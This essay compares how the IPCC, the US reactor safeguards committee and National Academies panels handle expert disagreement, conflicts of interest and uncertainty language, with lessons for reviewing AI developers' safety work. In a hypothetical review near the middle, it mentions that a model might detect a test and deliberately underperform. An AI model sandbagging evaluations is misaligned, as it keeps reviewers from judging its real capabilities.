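# How scientific assessment bodies handle expert disagreement, and what AI safety review can use

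## Three assessment bodies and the disputes they face

A scientific assessment body is a standing or temporary panel of experts that judges existing evidence to help a government or agency make a decision. It seldom runs its own experiments. Its members read other people's findings, argue about how far to believe them, and write down a view. Officials turn to such panels on subjects such as climate change, reactor safety and vaccines, usually because they cannot judge the evidence themselves and specialists do not all agree.

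Artificial intelligence now presents the same difficulty. A company that builds an advanced AI model tests it, adds safeguards and explains why it thinks the model is safe enough to release. Outside experts disagree about those reasons. Anyone designing a review of this work can borrow from older assessment bodies, three of which have long public records: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) and the study committees of the US National Academies.

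### Who asks, who writes and who approves

Two United Nations bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up the IPCC in 1988. The panel consists of 195 governments, whose representatives meet in plenary sessions. Hundreds of volunteer scientists write the reports. They assess the published literature but do no new research, and they may discuss the consequences of a policy but may not tell governments to adopt it (IPCC, 2024). Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC, 2013), a scoping meeting drafts an outline, and the governments then decide whether they want the report and agree its scope, schedule and budget. The main product, an assessment report, appears every five to seven years in three volumes (physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation), followed by a synthesis. The IPCC also produces special reports on single issues and manuals for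 counting national emissions.

The governments that commission an IPCC report also help word its summary at the end of the process. In a second fact sheet, the IPCC (2024) distinguishes three grades of endorsement. Governments "approve" the Summary for Policymakers, the short text at the front, line by line in consultation with the authors. They "adopt" the longer part of a synthesis report section by section. They "accept" the full chapters, meaning that they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not discussed each sentence.

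Countries can also disagree over matters that have little to do with climate science. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that countries settled the next year's budget on 4 December 2026. The October meeting before that was the sixth in a row to end without agreement on both the budget and the publication dates. Countries postponed the decision on the dates again, until March. They disagree about whether all three volumes of the current assessment should come out in time for the second "global stocktake", a UN review of climate action that ends in 2028. The United States had announced its withdrawal, and the IPCC responded in January 2026 that participation remains open to every UN member country and that the panel continues to decide by consensus.

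The ACRS is much smaller and works much closer to a decision. In 1953 it began advising the Atomic Energy Commission on the safety of the first civilian reactors, and it became a statutory body in 1957, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *A Compilation of Reports of The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards 1957-1984* (1985). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later took over the regulation of reactor safety. Under the U.S. Code's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* provision, the NRC appoints at most fifteen members for four-year terms, and the committee reviews the safety studies and licence applications referred to it. These include applications to build a plant and to run it, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* entry. The committee gives its members' collective opinion in a letter to the NRC, which then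 makes the decision.

The scope of future ACRS reviews is itself in dispute. A presidential order of May 2025 directed the NRC to cut the committee's functions to the legal minimum. The NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* page identifies that minimum as reports on new reactor facilities and on proposed safety standards. In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule focusing the committee on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technology. The rule takes effect 75 days after publication unless the agency receives significant adverse comments (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The ACRS chairman, Greg Halnon, backed the rule. In July, Democrats had objected to a bill that would limit independent reviews of new reactors (Patteson, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews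 of nuclear reactors*, 2026).

The National Academies are older than either and stand outside government. Congress chartered the National Academy of Sciences in 1863 to honour leading scientists and to advise the nation when called upon; academies of engineering and medicine have since joined it. They usually work through temporary committees of some 10 to 20 unpaid experts, each of which spends six months to two years on one set of questions. The National Academies' *NRC Report Development Procedures* sets out the steps (NRC here means the National Research Council, the Academies' operating arm, not the Nuclear Regulatory Commission). A sponsor, most often a federal agency, pays for the study and works with staff on a "statement of task" that fixes the questions. After that, the sponsor has no control over the study and gets no chance to suggest changes to the draft. Anonymous outside experts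 review the draft, and the committee must answer every comment but need not agree. The committee's members and Academies officials then sign off. The result is a consensus report, which all its authors approve as a joint statement, apart from any published dissent.

| | IPCC | ACRS | National Academies study committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who created it | Two UN bodies, in 1988 | Congress, by statute, in 1957; the committee had existed since 1953 | The Academies, for each study, under a charter from Congress of 1863 |
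| Who asks the question | Member governments, in plenary session | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, under the Atomic Energy Act | A sponsor, usually a federal agency, through a statement of task |
| What it produces | Assessment, special and methodology reports | Letters to the Commission | Usually a consensus report |
| Who must approve the text | Governments: the summary line by line, the full report as a whole | The committee itself | The committee and Academies officials, after outside review |
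| One decision or a whole field | A field | Mostly one decision at a time | Either, depending on the task |

The client has some influence over all three bodies, but at different stages. Governments take part when the IPCC settles the wording of its summary. The Commission chooses the members of the ACRS. A sponsor of the Academies helps frame the question but has no influence after that.

### Four kinds of disagreement

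Experts on a panel may disagree about what the data show, about which model or method to trust, about how much proof is enough, or about values. Disputes often mix these, so it helps to consider each one separately.

Disputes over data are the easiest to resolve, because correcting the data can be enough. In the 1990s, one satellite record showed the lower atmosphere hardly warming, while surface thermometers showed clear warming. Researchers later found that the satellites had been losing height and drifting in their orbits, which had distorted the readings. Correcting for this closed most of the gap.

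Two groups can also accept the same measurements but disagree about a model. Some sea level projections include the collapse of tall Antarctic ice cliffs under their own weight as the floating ice in front of them disappears. Others leave that process out and give a much smaller rise for the same warming. Evidence can settle a dispute like this if the models make different predictions that researchers can check. Often the predictions differ only under conditions that nobody has observed yet, and a government planning a sea wall cannot wait until 2100 to learn which group was right.

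Experts can also disagree about how much proof is enough. Suppose two engineers agree that a new reactor fuel has passed every test so far and that the tests were good. One would license it, while the other wants three more years of irradiation first. In their booklet for committee members, the Academies acknowledge that agencies must often decide before the science is conclusive. They tell committees on risk to separate conclusions based on evidence from those based on informed judgment, and to state and justify their assumptions. This helps show where the two engineers differ, but it doesn't tell them how much proof to require.

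People can agree on the size of a risk and still disagree, because of their values, about whether it is worth taking. US radiation rules have long required operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", so a plant must go below the legal limit if it reasonably can. In July 2026 the NRC proposed replacing that requirement with defined dose thresholds. In a September letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the agency for its technical justification and for the costs and benefits. Those questions have factual answers, and part of the underlying argument is factual too, since scientists dispute how much harm very small doses do. But even if everyone agreed on the number of cancers, they would still have to decide how much a plant should spend to prevent one, and how much risk its workers and neighbours should bear for cheaper electricity.

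A small calculation shows why more evidence cannot close that last gap. Let *p* be the probability that a product causes a serious accident, *H* the weight a reviewer gives to that accident, and *B* the weight the reviewer gives to the benefit that everyone forgoes if the product is refused. On a simple reckoning of expected costs, the reviewer should favour approval when *pH* is less than *B*, that is, when

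*p* < *B*/*H*.

Tests and studies can help estimate *p* and how many people an accident would hurt, but they cannot determine how heavily to weigh those injuries against the benefit. If one reviewer thinks the accident would be 100 times as bad as losing the product, she will accept a probability of up to 1%. A colleague who thinks it would be 20 times as bad will accept up to 5%. If both estimate the risk at 3%, they will give opposite advice even though they agree on the facts. Another year of testing that confirmed the 3% would not settle their disagreement. If it lowered the estimate to 0.1%, both would approve, but they would still weigh the harm differently and could disagree about the next product.

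By the same arithmetic, disputes over how much proof to require seem to be partly disputes over values. A reviewer who worries more about a wrong approval than a wrong refusal will ask for more tests, and will probably give technical reasons for them.

The three bodies try to keep value judgments out of their assessments, with varying success. Under the governing principles of the IPCC (2013), differing scientific views belong in the scientific document, while differences over policy or procedure go into the record of the meeting. The National Academies now state that they will avoid projects that would require value judgments and will not take on work for which the evidence is insufficient. The ACRS can avoid value judgments less easily. Whether a reactor is safe enough depends on how much risk is acceptable, and although the Commission's standards settle much of that in advance, by law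 the committee also advises on whether proposed standards are adequate.

### What there is to disagree about in a developer's safety work

An AI developer's "safety work" includes testing models, building safeguards and writing documents. The developer tests what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone break into a computer network, and how it tends to behave when given freedom to act. Safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters that block harmful answers, and monitoring of how customers use the model. The documents include safety cases and risk reports. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, for the single claim that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the risks from its own AI models. It can cover several dangers and may include the conclusion that some of them remain.

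Reviewers can read the same documents and still disagree in all four ways. In a hypothetical case, a developer gives its model fifty attempts at a task that would help an attacker and reports that the model failed every time.

One reviewer reads the transcripts and thinks that two of the "failures" came close enough to count as successes. A second reading by agreed criteria might settle this dispute about data. Another reviewer accepts the count but doubts the method. Perhaps the testers gave the model poor tools, or the model detected the test and underperformed. A third trusts the method but thinks fifty attempts are too few. She has a point, because a model that succeeded 6% of the time would still fail fifty times running in about one series in twenty, and a determined attacker can try far more than fifty times. The fourth accepts the evidence and thinks the remaining risk is very low,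 but does not think a company should impose even that risk on people who never agreed to it.

A vote among the four reviewers would record only how many were for and against, so the developer would learn very little about what to do next. More attempts might satisfy the third reviewer but would not address the fourth's concern.

### Surveying a field and reviewing a case

IPCC authors survey a large body of climate research by many independent groups, none of which is seeking a licence. Most of the disagreement they have to deal with is already in print. Under IPCC procedures, they should identify disparate views that have significant scientific or technical support, along with the arguments for each. If the evidence on some point is thin, they can say so and move on. Governments later decide what to do, outside the IPCC.

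Reviewing a case is different because one applicant wants permission for one thing. The applicant has produced much of the evidence, knows the design better than any reviewer, and stands to gain from a favourable answer. There may be few independent studies of that design, so disagreement tends to arise among the reviewers, or between them and the applicant, and nobody has written it up beforehand. Reviewers also cannot stop at "we do not know", because leaving an application undecided amounts to refusing it for the time being.

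Most of the work the law requires of the ACRS is of this second kind, but its history is more mixed. The NRC's compilation contains more than 1,000 ACRS reports from 1957 to 1984, in six volumes. The first three volumes review named projects, from the Advanced Test Reactor to the Zion plant, and include approvals, often with caveats, for every nuclear plant in the country. The other three cover generic subjects that come up at many plants, such as fire protection and emergency cooling. David Ward, who chaired the committee when the volumes appeared, conceded in his foreword that a few of the reports "may have been unwise". The Academies do both kinds of work, depending on what sponsors require. Their booklet's list of subjects includes climate change, which calls for a survey, and the Hubble Space Telescope, where the question was how NASA should keep one instrument working.

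A review of an AI developer resembles the ACRS's project reviews much more than an IPCC report. It covers one company and usually one model, most of the evidence comes from the company, some of it is confidential, and a release date is approaching. The IPCC designed its methods to weigh hundreds of published papers, so they may work badly on a few documents by a single author. They should work better on questions that recur from one developer to the next, such as whether a certain kind of test reliably shows what a model can do. A panel could survey the evidence on such a question once, much as the ACRS wrote about fire protection without waiting for the issue to come up at each new plant.

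## Choosing the members and wording the question

A panel surveying such a question can debate only the doubts that its members raise and that fall within the question's scope. If no member doubts the test or knows the doubters' case well enough to present it, the report will probably be unanimous, and readers may mistake that for agreement across the whole field.

A panel can leave out a minority view even if no one intends it to. Suppose one specialist in ten rejects a method that the other nine accept, and an official picks fifteen specialists at random. The chance that none of them rejects the method is 0.9^15, or about 21%. For a panel of ten, it is 35%. An organiser who wants the doubt heard therefore has to look for a doubter. But the number of doubters on the panel is then a poor guide to how common the doubt is among specialists, since a panel with two doubters and two defenders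 doesn't show that only one specialist in ten rejects the method.

### How members reach the panel

Under the IPCC's procedures, governments and observer organisations nominate experts for each part of a planned report. The bureau of each working group, a small body of scientists elected by governments, chooses the authors. It may also choose people it knows from their publications, even if nobody nominated them. Each chapter team should reflect the range of scientific views and include people from different regions, men and women, and both newcomers and experienced members, so the bureau has to balance these aims. A government that disliked a school of thought could decline to nominate its members, though others could still nominate them. A team that includes no doubters must still address the doubters' published papers.

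When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission fills a seat on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the committee may recommend candidates. Under the ACRS *Bylaws* (2026), it should consider their education and experience, their skill in nuclear safety, their availability, possible conflicts of interest and the balance of expertise for the work ahead, but the list does not include balance of opinion. The committee has at most fifteen seats, so it may have only one metallurgist and no other specialist to dispute that member's views on metallurgy. Members may serve repeated terms, and reappointment depends partly on their "contribution" and "professionalism". This does not show that the Commission drops awkward members, but members who want another term know that the Commission decides whether they get one.

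The National Academies have the most elaborate procedure. Staff assemble a list of candidates, taking suggestions from sponsors, professional groups and the public, and the president of the National Academy of Sciences approves it. A 1997 federal law, reprinted in the Office of Research Integrity's *Introduction to RCR*, requires the Academies to publish the names with brief biographies and to let the public comment. The comment period is 20 days. The membership stays provisional until the first meeting, where the members discuss their biases and conflicts of interest in closed session and consider what expertise they lack.

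This stage can change a panel's membership. The National Academies' committee for *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) gained three members around its first meeting, after public comments and two resignations. One knew molecular biology and two brought sociology and international experience. But the procedure depends heavily on candour. Merrill Goozner and Corrie Maudlin of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a health advocacy group, reported in *Ensuring Independence and Objectivity at the National Academies* (2006) that staff relied on what candidates disclosed about themselves and ran no background checks. They also doubted that people who had barely met would challenge one another's fitness to serve.

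### A point of view and a conflict of interest

The National Academies have long told committee members that they expect them to have points of view and try to balance those views. According to the Academies' *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003), bias usually comes from intellectual conviction or close association with a group, and the Academies normally address it by appointing someone who leans the other way. A person is too biased to serve only if they are totally committed to one view and unwilling to consider contrary evidence.

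A conflict of interest is an interest, ordinarily financial, that the committee's work could directly affect. It must be capable of significantly impairing the member's objectivity or of giving someone an unfair competitive advantage. The interests of a spouse or employer count too. Past interests generally do not. The test ignores character: a member with shares in an affected company has a conflict even if she would never let them sway her. She cannot serve unless the Academies judge the conflict unavoidable, for example because they can find no comparable expert without one, and promptly disclose it. (Many AI safety experts have worked for a developer, so a review panel there could often face this choice.)

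The ACRS makes a similar distinction in its bylaws. A chairman who strongly advocates one side of a controversial item should let the vice chairman preside, but he keeps his vote. A member with a conflict of interest must withdraw from the deliberations. He may still ask factual questions and correct misunderstandings, as long as he neither criticises nor endorses the work under review.

A scientist whose career rests on one of the disputed methods doesn't fit neatly into either category. For example, a glaciologist might have spent twenty years building the ice-cliff models that predict a faster rise in sea level, and her reputation, her students' prospects and her next grant might all depend on them. Under the 2003 policy, she could join a general study of sea level, because the Academies regard it as normal for the evidence to include members' own papers. If the sponsor asked whether her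 models were good enough for planning sea walls, she would have a conflict, because nobody may join a committee whose central purpose is to judge their own work. She could still appear as a witness. Her grants could also disqualify her from a study of whether an agency should keep funding her programme. Speeches in favour of the models would normally count only as bias.

So the same woman, with the same stake in being right, may or may not be allowed to serve, depending on how the sponsor words the question. The rules largely treat that stake as a point of view. This is hard to defend, because twenty years of work could easily influence her more than a few thousand dollars of shares. But excluding everyone with such a stake would be worse, because it would remove the people who understand the method best and might leave it to be judged by the builders of rival models, who also have careers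 to protect. For the broad study, it seems better to appoint her along with one of those rivals and someone who uses neither model. For the narrow study, she should give evidence to the committee rather than serve on it.

The distinction between a financial conflict and a point of view can also favour one side of a dispute. The Animal Welfare Institute's *National Academies' Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria* concerns a committee on the need for monkeys and other primates in government-funded medical research. Three of the committee's four specific questions were about methods that use no animals, but ten of its 13 provisional members had used animals in research. Only three had expertise in the alternatives, and two of those three also used animals. Under the National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), which covers their oversight boards,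 a research grant does not create a conflict if the funder awards it on merit and does not control the work or its publication. The rules for study committees have contained a similar exemption. A primate researcher funded by public grants could therefore be treated as having only a point of view, while a paid adviser to a company selling an alternative would have a conflict.

Republicans in Congress have attacked the distinction on different grounds. In an April 2026 letter, the House Science Committee (2026) objected to members of an Academies panel on the causes of extreme weather who had ties to nonprofit groups supporting climate lawsuits. The committee asked why financial conflicts disqualify members when other kinds do not. Under the current policy, people with strongly held views may serve if they are "open to new learning", and the committee also asked how the Academies judge that.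 This is a fair question, because openness is much harder to check than a shareholding.

### Evidence that the screening fails

Goozner and Maudlin examined 21 Academies committees with 320 members. They found that at least 56 members (18%) had a direct conflict of interest, defined as a financial tie within the previous five years to a company or industry with a stake in the study. They also classed 66 members as leaning towards industry and only nine as closely aligned with environmental or public-interest groups. On a panel about capturing and storing carbon dioxide, ten of the 11 members had ties to the petroleum, energy or chemical industries.

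The 18% applies only to the committees studied, not to the Academies as a whole, because the committees were not chosen at random and most dealt with regulation of health or the environment. It also does not measure how often the Academies broke their own rules, because those rules covered only current interests. In one case, a researcher joined a committee on the benefits and risks of seafood a few months before a journal published his study of fish consumption, partly funded by tuna and food-processing groups. The Academies saw no conflict because he had finished and submitted the study before the committee formed. The contrast between 66 and nine is more troubling, although it partly reflects the method. Long-term financial relationships could put someone in the industry group, while the other group was for people who worked for public-interest organisations or whose writings identified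 them with one.

According to Schmidt (2006), in *Research Issues*, the Academies replied that a five-year rule would make it nearly impossible to recruit qualified experts. Goozner acknowledged to Schmidt that he had found no evidence that industry ties had altered a committee's conclusions. He wondered whether the ties made committees less bold, which cannot be determined from a study of membership.

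Krimsky and Schwab (2017), in *Conflicts of interest among committee members*, later came closer to testing the Academies by their own standard. They investigated the 20 members of the committee that wrote the report on genetically engineered crops. They looked for six kinds of financial interest connected with such crops, including patents, shares, consulting and company research funding, from about three years before the study began, with no minimum value. Six members had at least one such interest. Five had received company research funding and five had patents or patent applications; four had both. The report had disclosed none of these interests and stated that the committee had identified no conflicts.

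Five of the six held their patents or funding while they served, so they also appeared to meet the Academies' definition. All the interests that Krimsky and Schwab found favoured genetic engineering. The six members also supplied all of the committee's expertise in several central subjects, including plant breeding and molecular biology. If Krimsky and Schwab are right, nobody on the committee without a similar stake knew these subjects well enough to challenge the six as an equal. Krimsky and Schwab worked from public records and could not see the members' confidential forms or personal investments, so they may have missed some interests. Schwab worked for an advocacy group, Food & Water Watch, but readers can check the patents and funding acknowledgements that the paper lists.

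The National Academies (2017) replied that every member had complied with the policy and called it "unfair and disingenuous" to substitute another definition. This answers the complaint about the wider definition but does not explain why five apparently current interests fell outside the Academies' own definition. Outsiders could not work out the reason because the forms were confidential.

Within weeks, the Academies began naming members' conflicts in the reports themselves rather than only online, and applied the same disclosure rules to staff, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education. *Making Medicines Affordable* (2018), a National Academies study of drug prices, has an appendix of such disclosures. These changes help only with conflicts that the Academies recognise. The year before, they had recognised 14 among some 5,500 panel experts, or about one in 400, compared with CSPI's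 figure of nearly one in five. The samples differ, but much of the gap probably comes from how each defines a conflict.

A new policy in September 2021 required members to disclose relevant relationships from the past five years, but past ties still do not disqualify them. The minimum value for an asset to count rose from $10,000 to $15,000, although Krimsky and Schwab had recommended no minimum. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found the policy too weak. POGO (2021) pointed to a report from earlier that year in which the committee advised Congress against making drug makers repay the cost of medicine wasted because they sell it in oversized vials. Two of the committee's 14 members had conflicts that the Academies had disclosed as unavoidable, and at least seven more had current or past ties to drug companies that the report did not mention.

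POGO also wanted the Academies to publish candidates' ties when they announce a slate. This looks like the easiest of the proposed reforms to defend, because it excludes nobody and gives the public something to comment on before the committee starts work.

### What the question leaves out

At the Academies, the National Research Council's governing board must approve each statement of task. The wording affects who may serve, as with the glaciologist. In 2005 the Academies chose a scientific adviser to Genentech, a biotechnology company, to chair a committee on guidelines for stem cell research. Staff saw no conflict because the questions concerned bioethics and, in their view, the answers would not affect the industry differentially.

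A statement of task can also keep a dispute out of a study. If a sponsor asks how far the sea will rise by 2100 assuming Antarctica's ice cliffs stay standing, the committee can agree on an answer without discussing whether they will. A sponsor might also ask what the models that best match twentieth-century records predict. This could exclude the ice-cliff models, because the collapse they describe had hardly begun in those years, but the exclusion is harder to notice because the condition sounds like a quality standard. Studies need some limits if they are to finish, but those limits mislead when people quote the answer without the condition.

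A committee that spots the problem early can ask the sponsor and the board to change the task. The best time to ask is at the first meeting, while the membership is still provisional, because a new question may need new members. If the task isn't changed, the committee can state the assumption next to every conclusion that depends on it, or list the excluded dispute as a question for another study. A member who thinks the report would still be misleading can dissent.

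Critics may suspect that the organisers have settled the answer in advance. In August 2025 the Academies began a rapid review of whether greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare, after the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to withdraw its finding that they do. No agency appeared to have asked for the review, and the House Oversight Committee complained about this in *Comer Investigates the National Academy of Sciences for Undermining the EPA* (2025). A year later the committee (2026) charged that the Academies had decided the result before they started. Drew Shindell, a member of the panel, said in Inside Climate News' *Fossil-Fuel Funded GOP Leaders* that the members agreed on the overall conclusions because the science is very well established. Three of the members had worked for the oil and gas industry.

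Unanimity alone cannot settle which account is right. Comparing the result with those of panels chosen differently is a better check. The IPCC, with far more authors and a different nomination system, reached the same answer as the Academies' panel. This check is imperfect because several members of the Academies' panel had also worked on IPCC reports.

No sponsor drafts a task for each ACRS study, but the committee's remit similarly limits what it examines. Under the 2026 bylaws, it advises on the hazards of existing plants only when the Commission directs it to, so a dispute about an ageing plant may never reach its agenda. If the committee decides that a matter does not warrant a letter, a member who believes this leaves a safety concern unaddressed may write personally to the Commission or its staff. The member must make clear that the views expressed are not the committee's, and may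 not use committee resources to prepare the technical content.

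## Rating evidence and agreement, and being understood

Once a panel has its members and its question, it must decide how far to believe what it reads, then explain that judgment in words officials will understand. In the IPCC's first two assessments, author teams expressed doubt in many different ways. The IPCC has since given them a calibrated language, a fixed set of words with defined meanings. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the current version.

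### From two ratings to a level of confidence

Early on, before rating any findings, each chapter team should decide which questions need a joint answer and which need a description of several views. The team should also agree on a balanced way of discussing these questions before a particular dispute arises. The note warns that groups tend to converge on a view once someone has expressed it and then become too sure of it, and that people stay too close to figures from earlier versions. As one remedy, it suggests that each author write down their own assessment of the uncertainty before the discussion starts. A team that skips this step may give important views too little attention and publish too narrow a range. If authors change their minds during the discussion, the team should notice and leave time to review the changes.

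Next, the authors rate the evidence for a finding as "limited", "medium" or "robust". The rating depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, which can include theory, observations, models and expert judgment. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of good research give consistent results.

They rate agreement separately, as "low", "medium" or "high". In a paper explaining the note, Mastrandrea, Mach and colleagues (2011) define agreement as the degree of consensus across the scientific community, not just among a chapter's authors. It depends partly on whether the explanation behind a finding is established, one of several competing explanations, or speculative. Agreement also differs from consistency, because three weak studies can give the same result without convincing many specialists.

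The two ratings together support a level of confidence, the IPCC's term for a qualitative judgment of a finding's validity. The five levels are "very low", "low", "medium", "high" and "very high". The grid shows when authors may assign a confidence level.

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | If possible | If possible | Yes |
| Medium agreement | If possible | If possible | If possible |
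| Low agreement | No | If possible | If possible |

If authors cannot assign a level, they publish the two ratings instead, for example "robust evidence, medium agreement". The note has no explicit rule for three of the squares (medium evidence with medium or low agreement, and limited evidence with medium agreement). According to the 2011 paper, authors should assign a level in these squares too whenever they can.

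Confidence rises towards the top right of the grid, but the note has no formula for converting a square into a confidence level. Two teams could therefore give a finding the same two ratings and still publish different levels of confidence. Under the note, authors should present findings with "low" or "very low" confidence only for areas of major concern, and should explain why they are presenting them.

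In the fourth assessment, a confidence level could stand for a numerical probability, such as "about 8 out of 10 chance". In a 2010 review, the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies, recommended that the IPCC stop using the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* explains that the new note kept the names of the levels but removed the numbers. Under the new note, readers should not interpret confidence as a probability.

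### When authors can give a probability

The IPCC has a separate likelihood scale for probabilities, in which each term stands for a stated range. Authors can base a likelihood on statistics, models or formal elicitation (a structured way of collecting experts' probabilities).

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
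| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | Over 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

*Additional terms that authors may use when appropriate.

Most of the probability ranges extend to either 0% or 100%, so they overlap. An outcome with a 97% chance is "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely" all at once, and authors should choose the most informative term. The boundaries are also "fuzzy", so an outcome with a 65% chance can still count as "likely". "About as likely as not" means a probability near the middle of the scale, and authors must not use it to mean that nobody knows.

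These ranges can be too wide for a decision. In the earlier calculation, one reviewer would accept a risk of up to 1% and her colleague up to 5%. If a panel told them that an accident was "very unlikely", neither would know whether to approve the product, because the term covers probabilities from 0 to 10%. According to the note, authors who have enough information should preferably give a more precise range or the full probability distribution.

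Six criteria, labelled A to F, help authors choose among these wordings. The criteria start from how much the authors know about the quantity.

| | What the authors know | What they should report |
|---|---|---|
| A | The quantity is ambiguous, or they understand the processes behind it poorly or cannot measure them | The two ratings, without a confidence level |
| B | Its direction, but little about its size | Confidence if possible, otherwise the two ratings |
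| C | Its order of magnitude | The same as B, plus their confidence in any assumption that strongly affects the estimate |
| D | A range | A likelihood or probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| E | The probability of an event or a range of outcomes | A likelihood, provided that confidence is high or very high |
| F | A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, on the same condition |

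For instance, authors who know only that warming will reduce a crop's yield would use B. If several models estimated the loss at 5–15%, they could use D. Under E and F, they need not state their confidence, because readers should assume it is high. The 2011 paper allows authors to give a probability with lower confidence in some cases, but they must then state the confidence level.

Whatever words they choose, the authors must explain in the chapter how they judged the evidence and agreement behind the finding. This explanation, called a traceable account, may describe their standards of evidence, how they combined different kinds of research and what they assumed. Each key finding in the chapter's executive summary refers to the section that contains its account, so a reader who doubts a rating can look up the reasons. When the evidence is overwhelming, authors may state the finding as a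 fact, without the calibrated terms. The fourth assessment did this when it described the warming of the climate system as "unequivocal".

The IPCC used the 2010 note for its fifth and sixth assessments, according to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme's book on the panel. The seventh assessment does not appear to have changed the note. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026) for a February workshop on assessment methods still cites it as the basis for confidence statements. The panel has not endorsed that paper, but a slide in the IPCC's *Workshops on Engaging Diverse Knowledge Systems and on Methods of Assessment* (2026) describes the same two ratings. An earlier workshop, summarised by the University of East Anglia, had called for new uncertainty rules that work across disciplines. If new rules come now, some authors will already have written a good deal under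 the old ones. The first draft of the physical science volume went to expert reviewers from 10 August to 2 October 2026, on dates the IPCC (2026) announced in July.

### Two findings with the same label

An invented example shows how the grid can include information that a confidence level can leave out. A chapter team is assessing a fish stock that has shrunk by half. One proposed finding is that warmer water was the main cause. Another is that most of the remaining fish will have moved north into another country's waters by 2050.

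For the first finding, the team has thirty years of surveys, laboratory tests of how well the fish tolerate heat, and population models from two independent groups. The work is good, and all three kinds of evidence point to warming, so the team rates the evidence as robust. But specialists disagree about the cause. One school thinks unreported fishing caused most of the damage, and that the models point to warming because they rely on official catch figures. Both schools have published serious arguments, so the team rates agreement as low.

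For the second finding, the team has one tagging study of sixty fish and one simple model, so it rates the evidence as limited. Agreement is still high, because nearly every specialist accepts the finding, expecting a cold-water fish to follow cold water.

The authors know the direction of both effects better than their size, so criterion B applies and they should assign a confidence level if they can. The grid allows it in both cases. After discussion, they choose "medium confidence" for each and explain their reasons in the chapter. The summary gives only the two findings, each followed by "medium confidence".

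The two findings would look the same to a fisheries minister reading the summary, but they call for different action. An audit of past catches might settle the first dispute, but another ten years of surveys might not, because both schools already accept the surveys. The minister also needs to know that the rival explanation exists, because if fishing caused the decline, a smaller quota would do more good than she might otherwise expect. Nobody is offering a rival explanation for the second finding, so more tagging is the obvious next step, and one good study could change everyone's mind.

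Suppose we asked the specialists for probabilities. On the first finding, half might say 90% and half 30%, for an average of 60%. On the second, everyone might say 60%. The averages match, but an audit that vindicated one school would move the first figure a long way. (An AI developer told only that reviewers had "medium confidence" in its tests would have a similar problem. It would not know whether to run more of them or to find out why the reviewers disagreed about the ones it had.)

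Nothing in the note stops authors from printing the two ratings beside the confidence level. This would add four words to each finding.

### How authors use the scales

Evidence and agreement ratings rarely appear in the summaries of IPCC reports. In *Confident, likely, or both?* (2020), Janzwood counted the uncertainty terms in three special reports, on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on the ocean and frozen regions. The ratings were still common in the chapters, but they made up none of the terms in the first summary, 1.5% in the second and 0.5% in the third. Confidence levels made up 79%, 94% and 98.5%, respectively.

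Low-certainty statements were also scarcer in the summaries than in the chapters. Janzwood interviewed 14 people who had worked on the land and ocean reports, most of them authors, and they attributed this mainly to limited space and the need for governments to approve the text. One author imagined governments asking, "Tell us the things you know, not the things you don't know." The request is understandable, but someone who reads only the summary sees a selection that favors the surer findings and may overestimate how much scientists know. This could do the most harm when the uncertain outcome is also dangerous, as with a rapid collapse of Antarctic ice.

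Most of the interviewees treated the grid as a conversion table. They would turn "limited evidence, high agreement" into "medium confidence", as the invented team did with its migrating fish, but were unsure what to do with "robust evidence, medium agreement". Two others thought the ratings described the literature, while a confidence level committed the authors to a judgment of their own. If both kinds of author work on one report, the same confidence level can come from a mechanical conversion in one chapter and from the authors' own judgment in another.

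The interviewees also disagreed about what "very likely" meant. Most took it to describe the output of a particular model or statistical analysis, which could be wrong if the model was poor. One thought it meant practically the same as "very high confidence". For some glacier projections, the team had figures from models but thought the models rather simple, so they reported "medium confidence" instead of a likelihood. One member admitted that the team had not done this consistently.

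Some teams wrote their text first and added the terms later, once they knew which findings would go into the executive summary. This seems backwards, because the rating should influence how the finding is worded. Interviewees mainly blamed a lack of time. Most authors do IPCC work on top of their jobs, often in the evenings and at weekends. Janzwood recommends that each chapter team fix its rules for converting ratings into confidence at the start and print them in the chapter. Chapters could still differ, but readers could see why. Only two of the 14 interviewees had worked on an earlier physical science volume, where likelihood terms are most common, so the confusion over "very likely" may be smaller there.

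A larger survey found similar problems. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, questioned authors from the sixth assessment cycle. Of the physical scientists, 81% said they followed the note always or very frequently, compared with 53% of the social scientists and 50% of the engineers. Although 346 authors opened the survey, they could skip questions, and the 81% figure comes from only 16 people. Some authors thought the scales were poorly suited to their subjects. One asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?"

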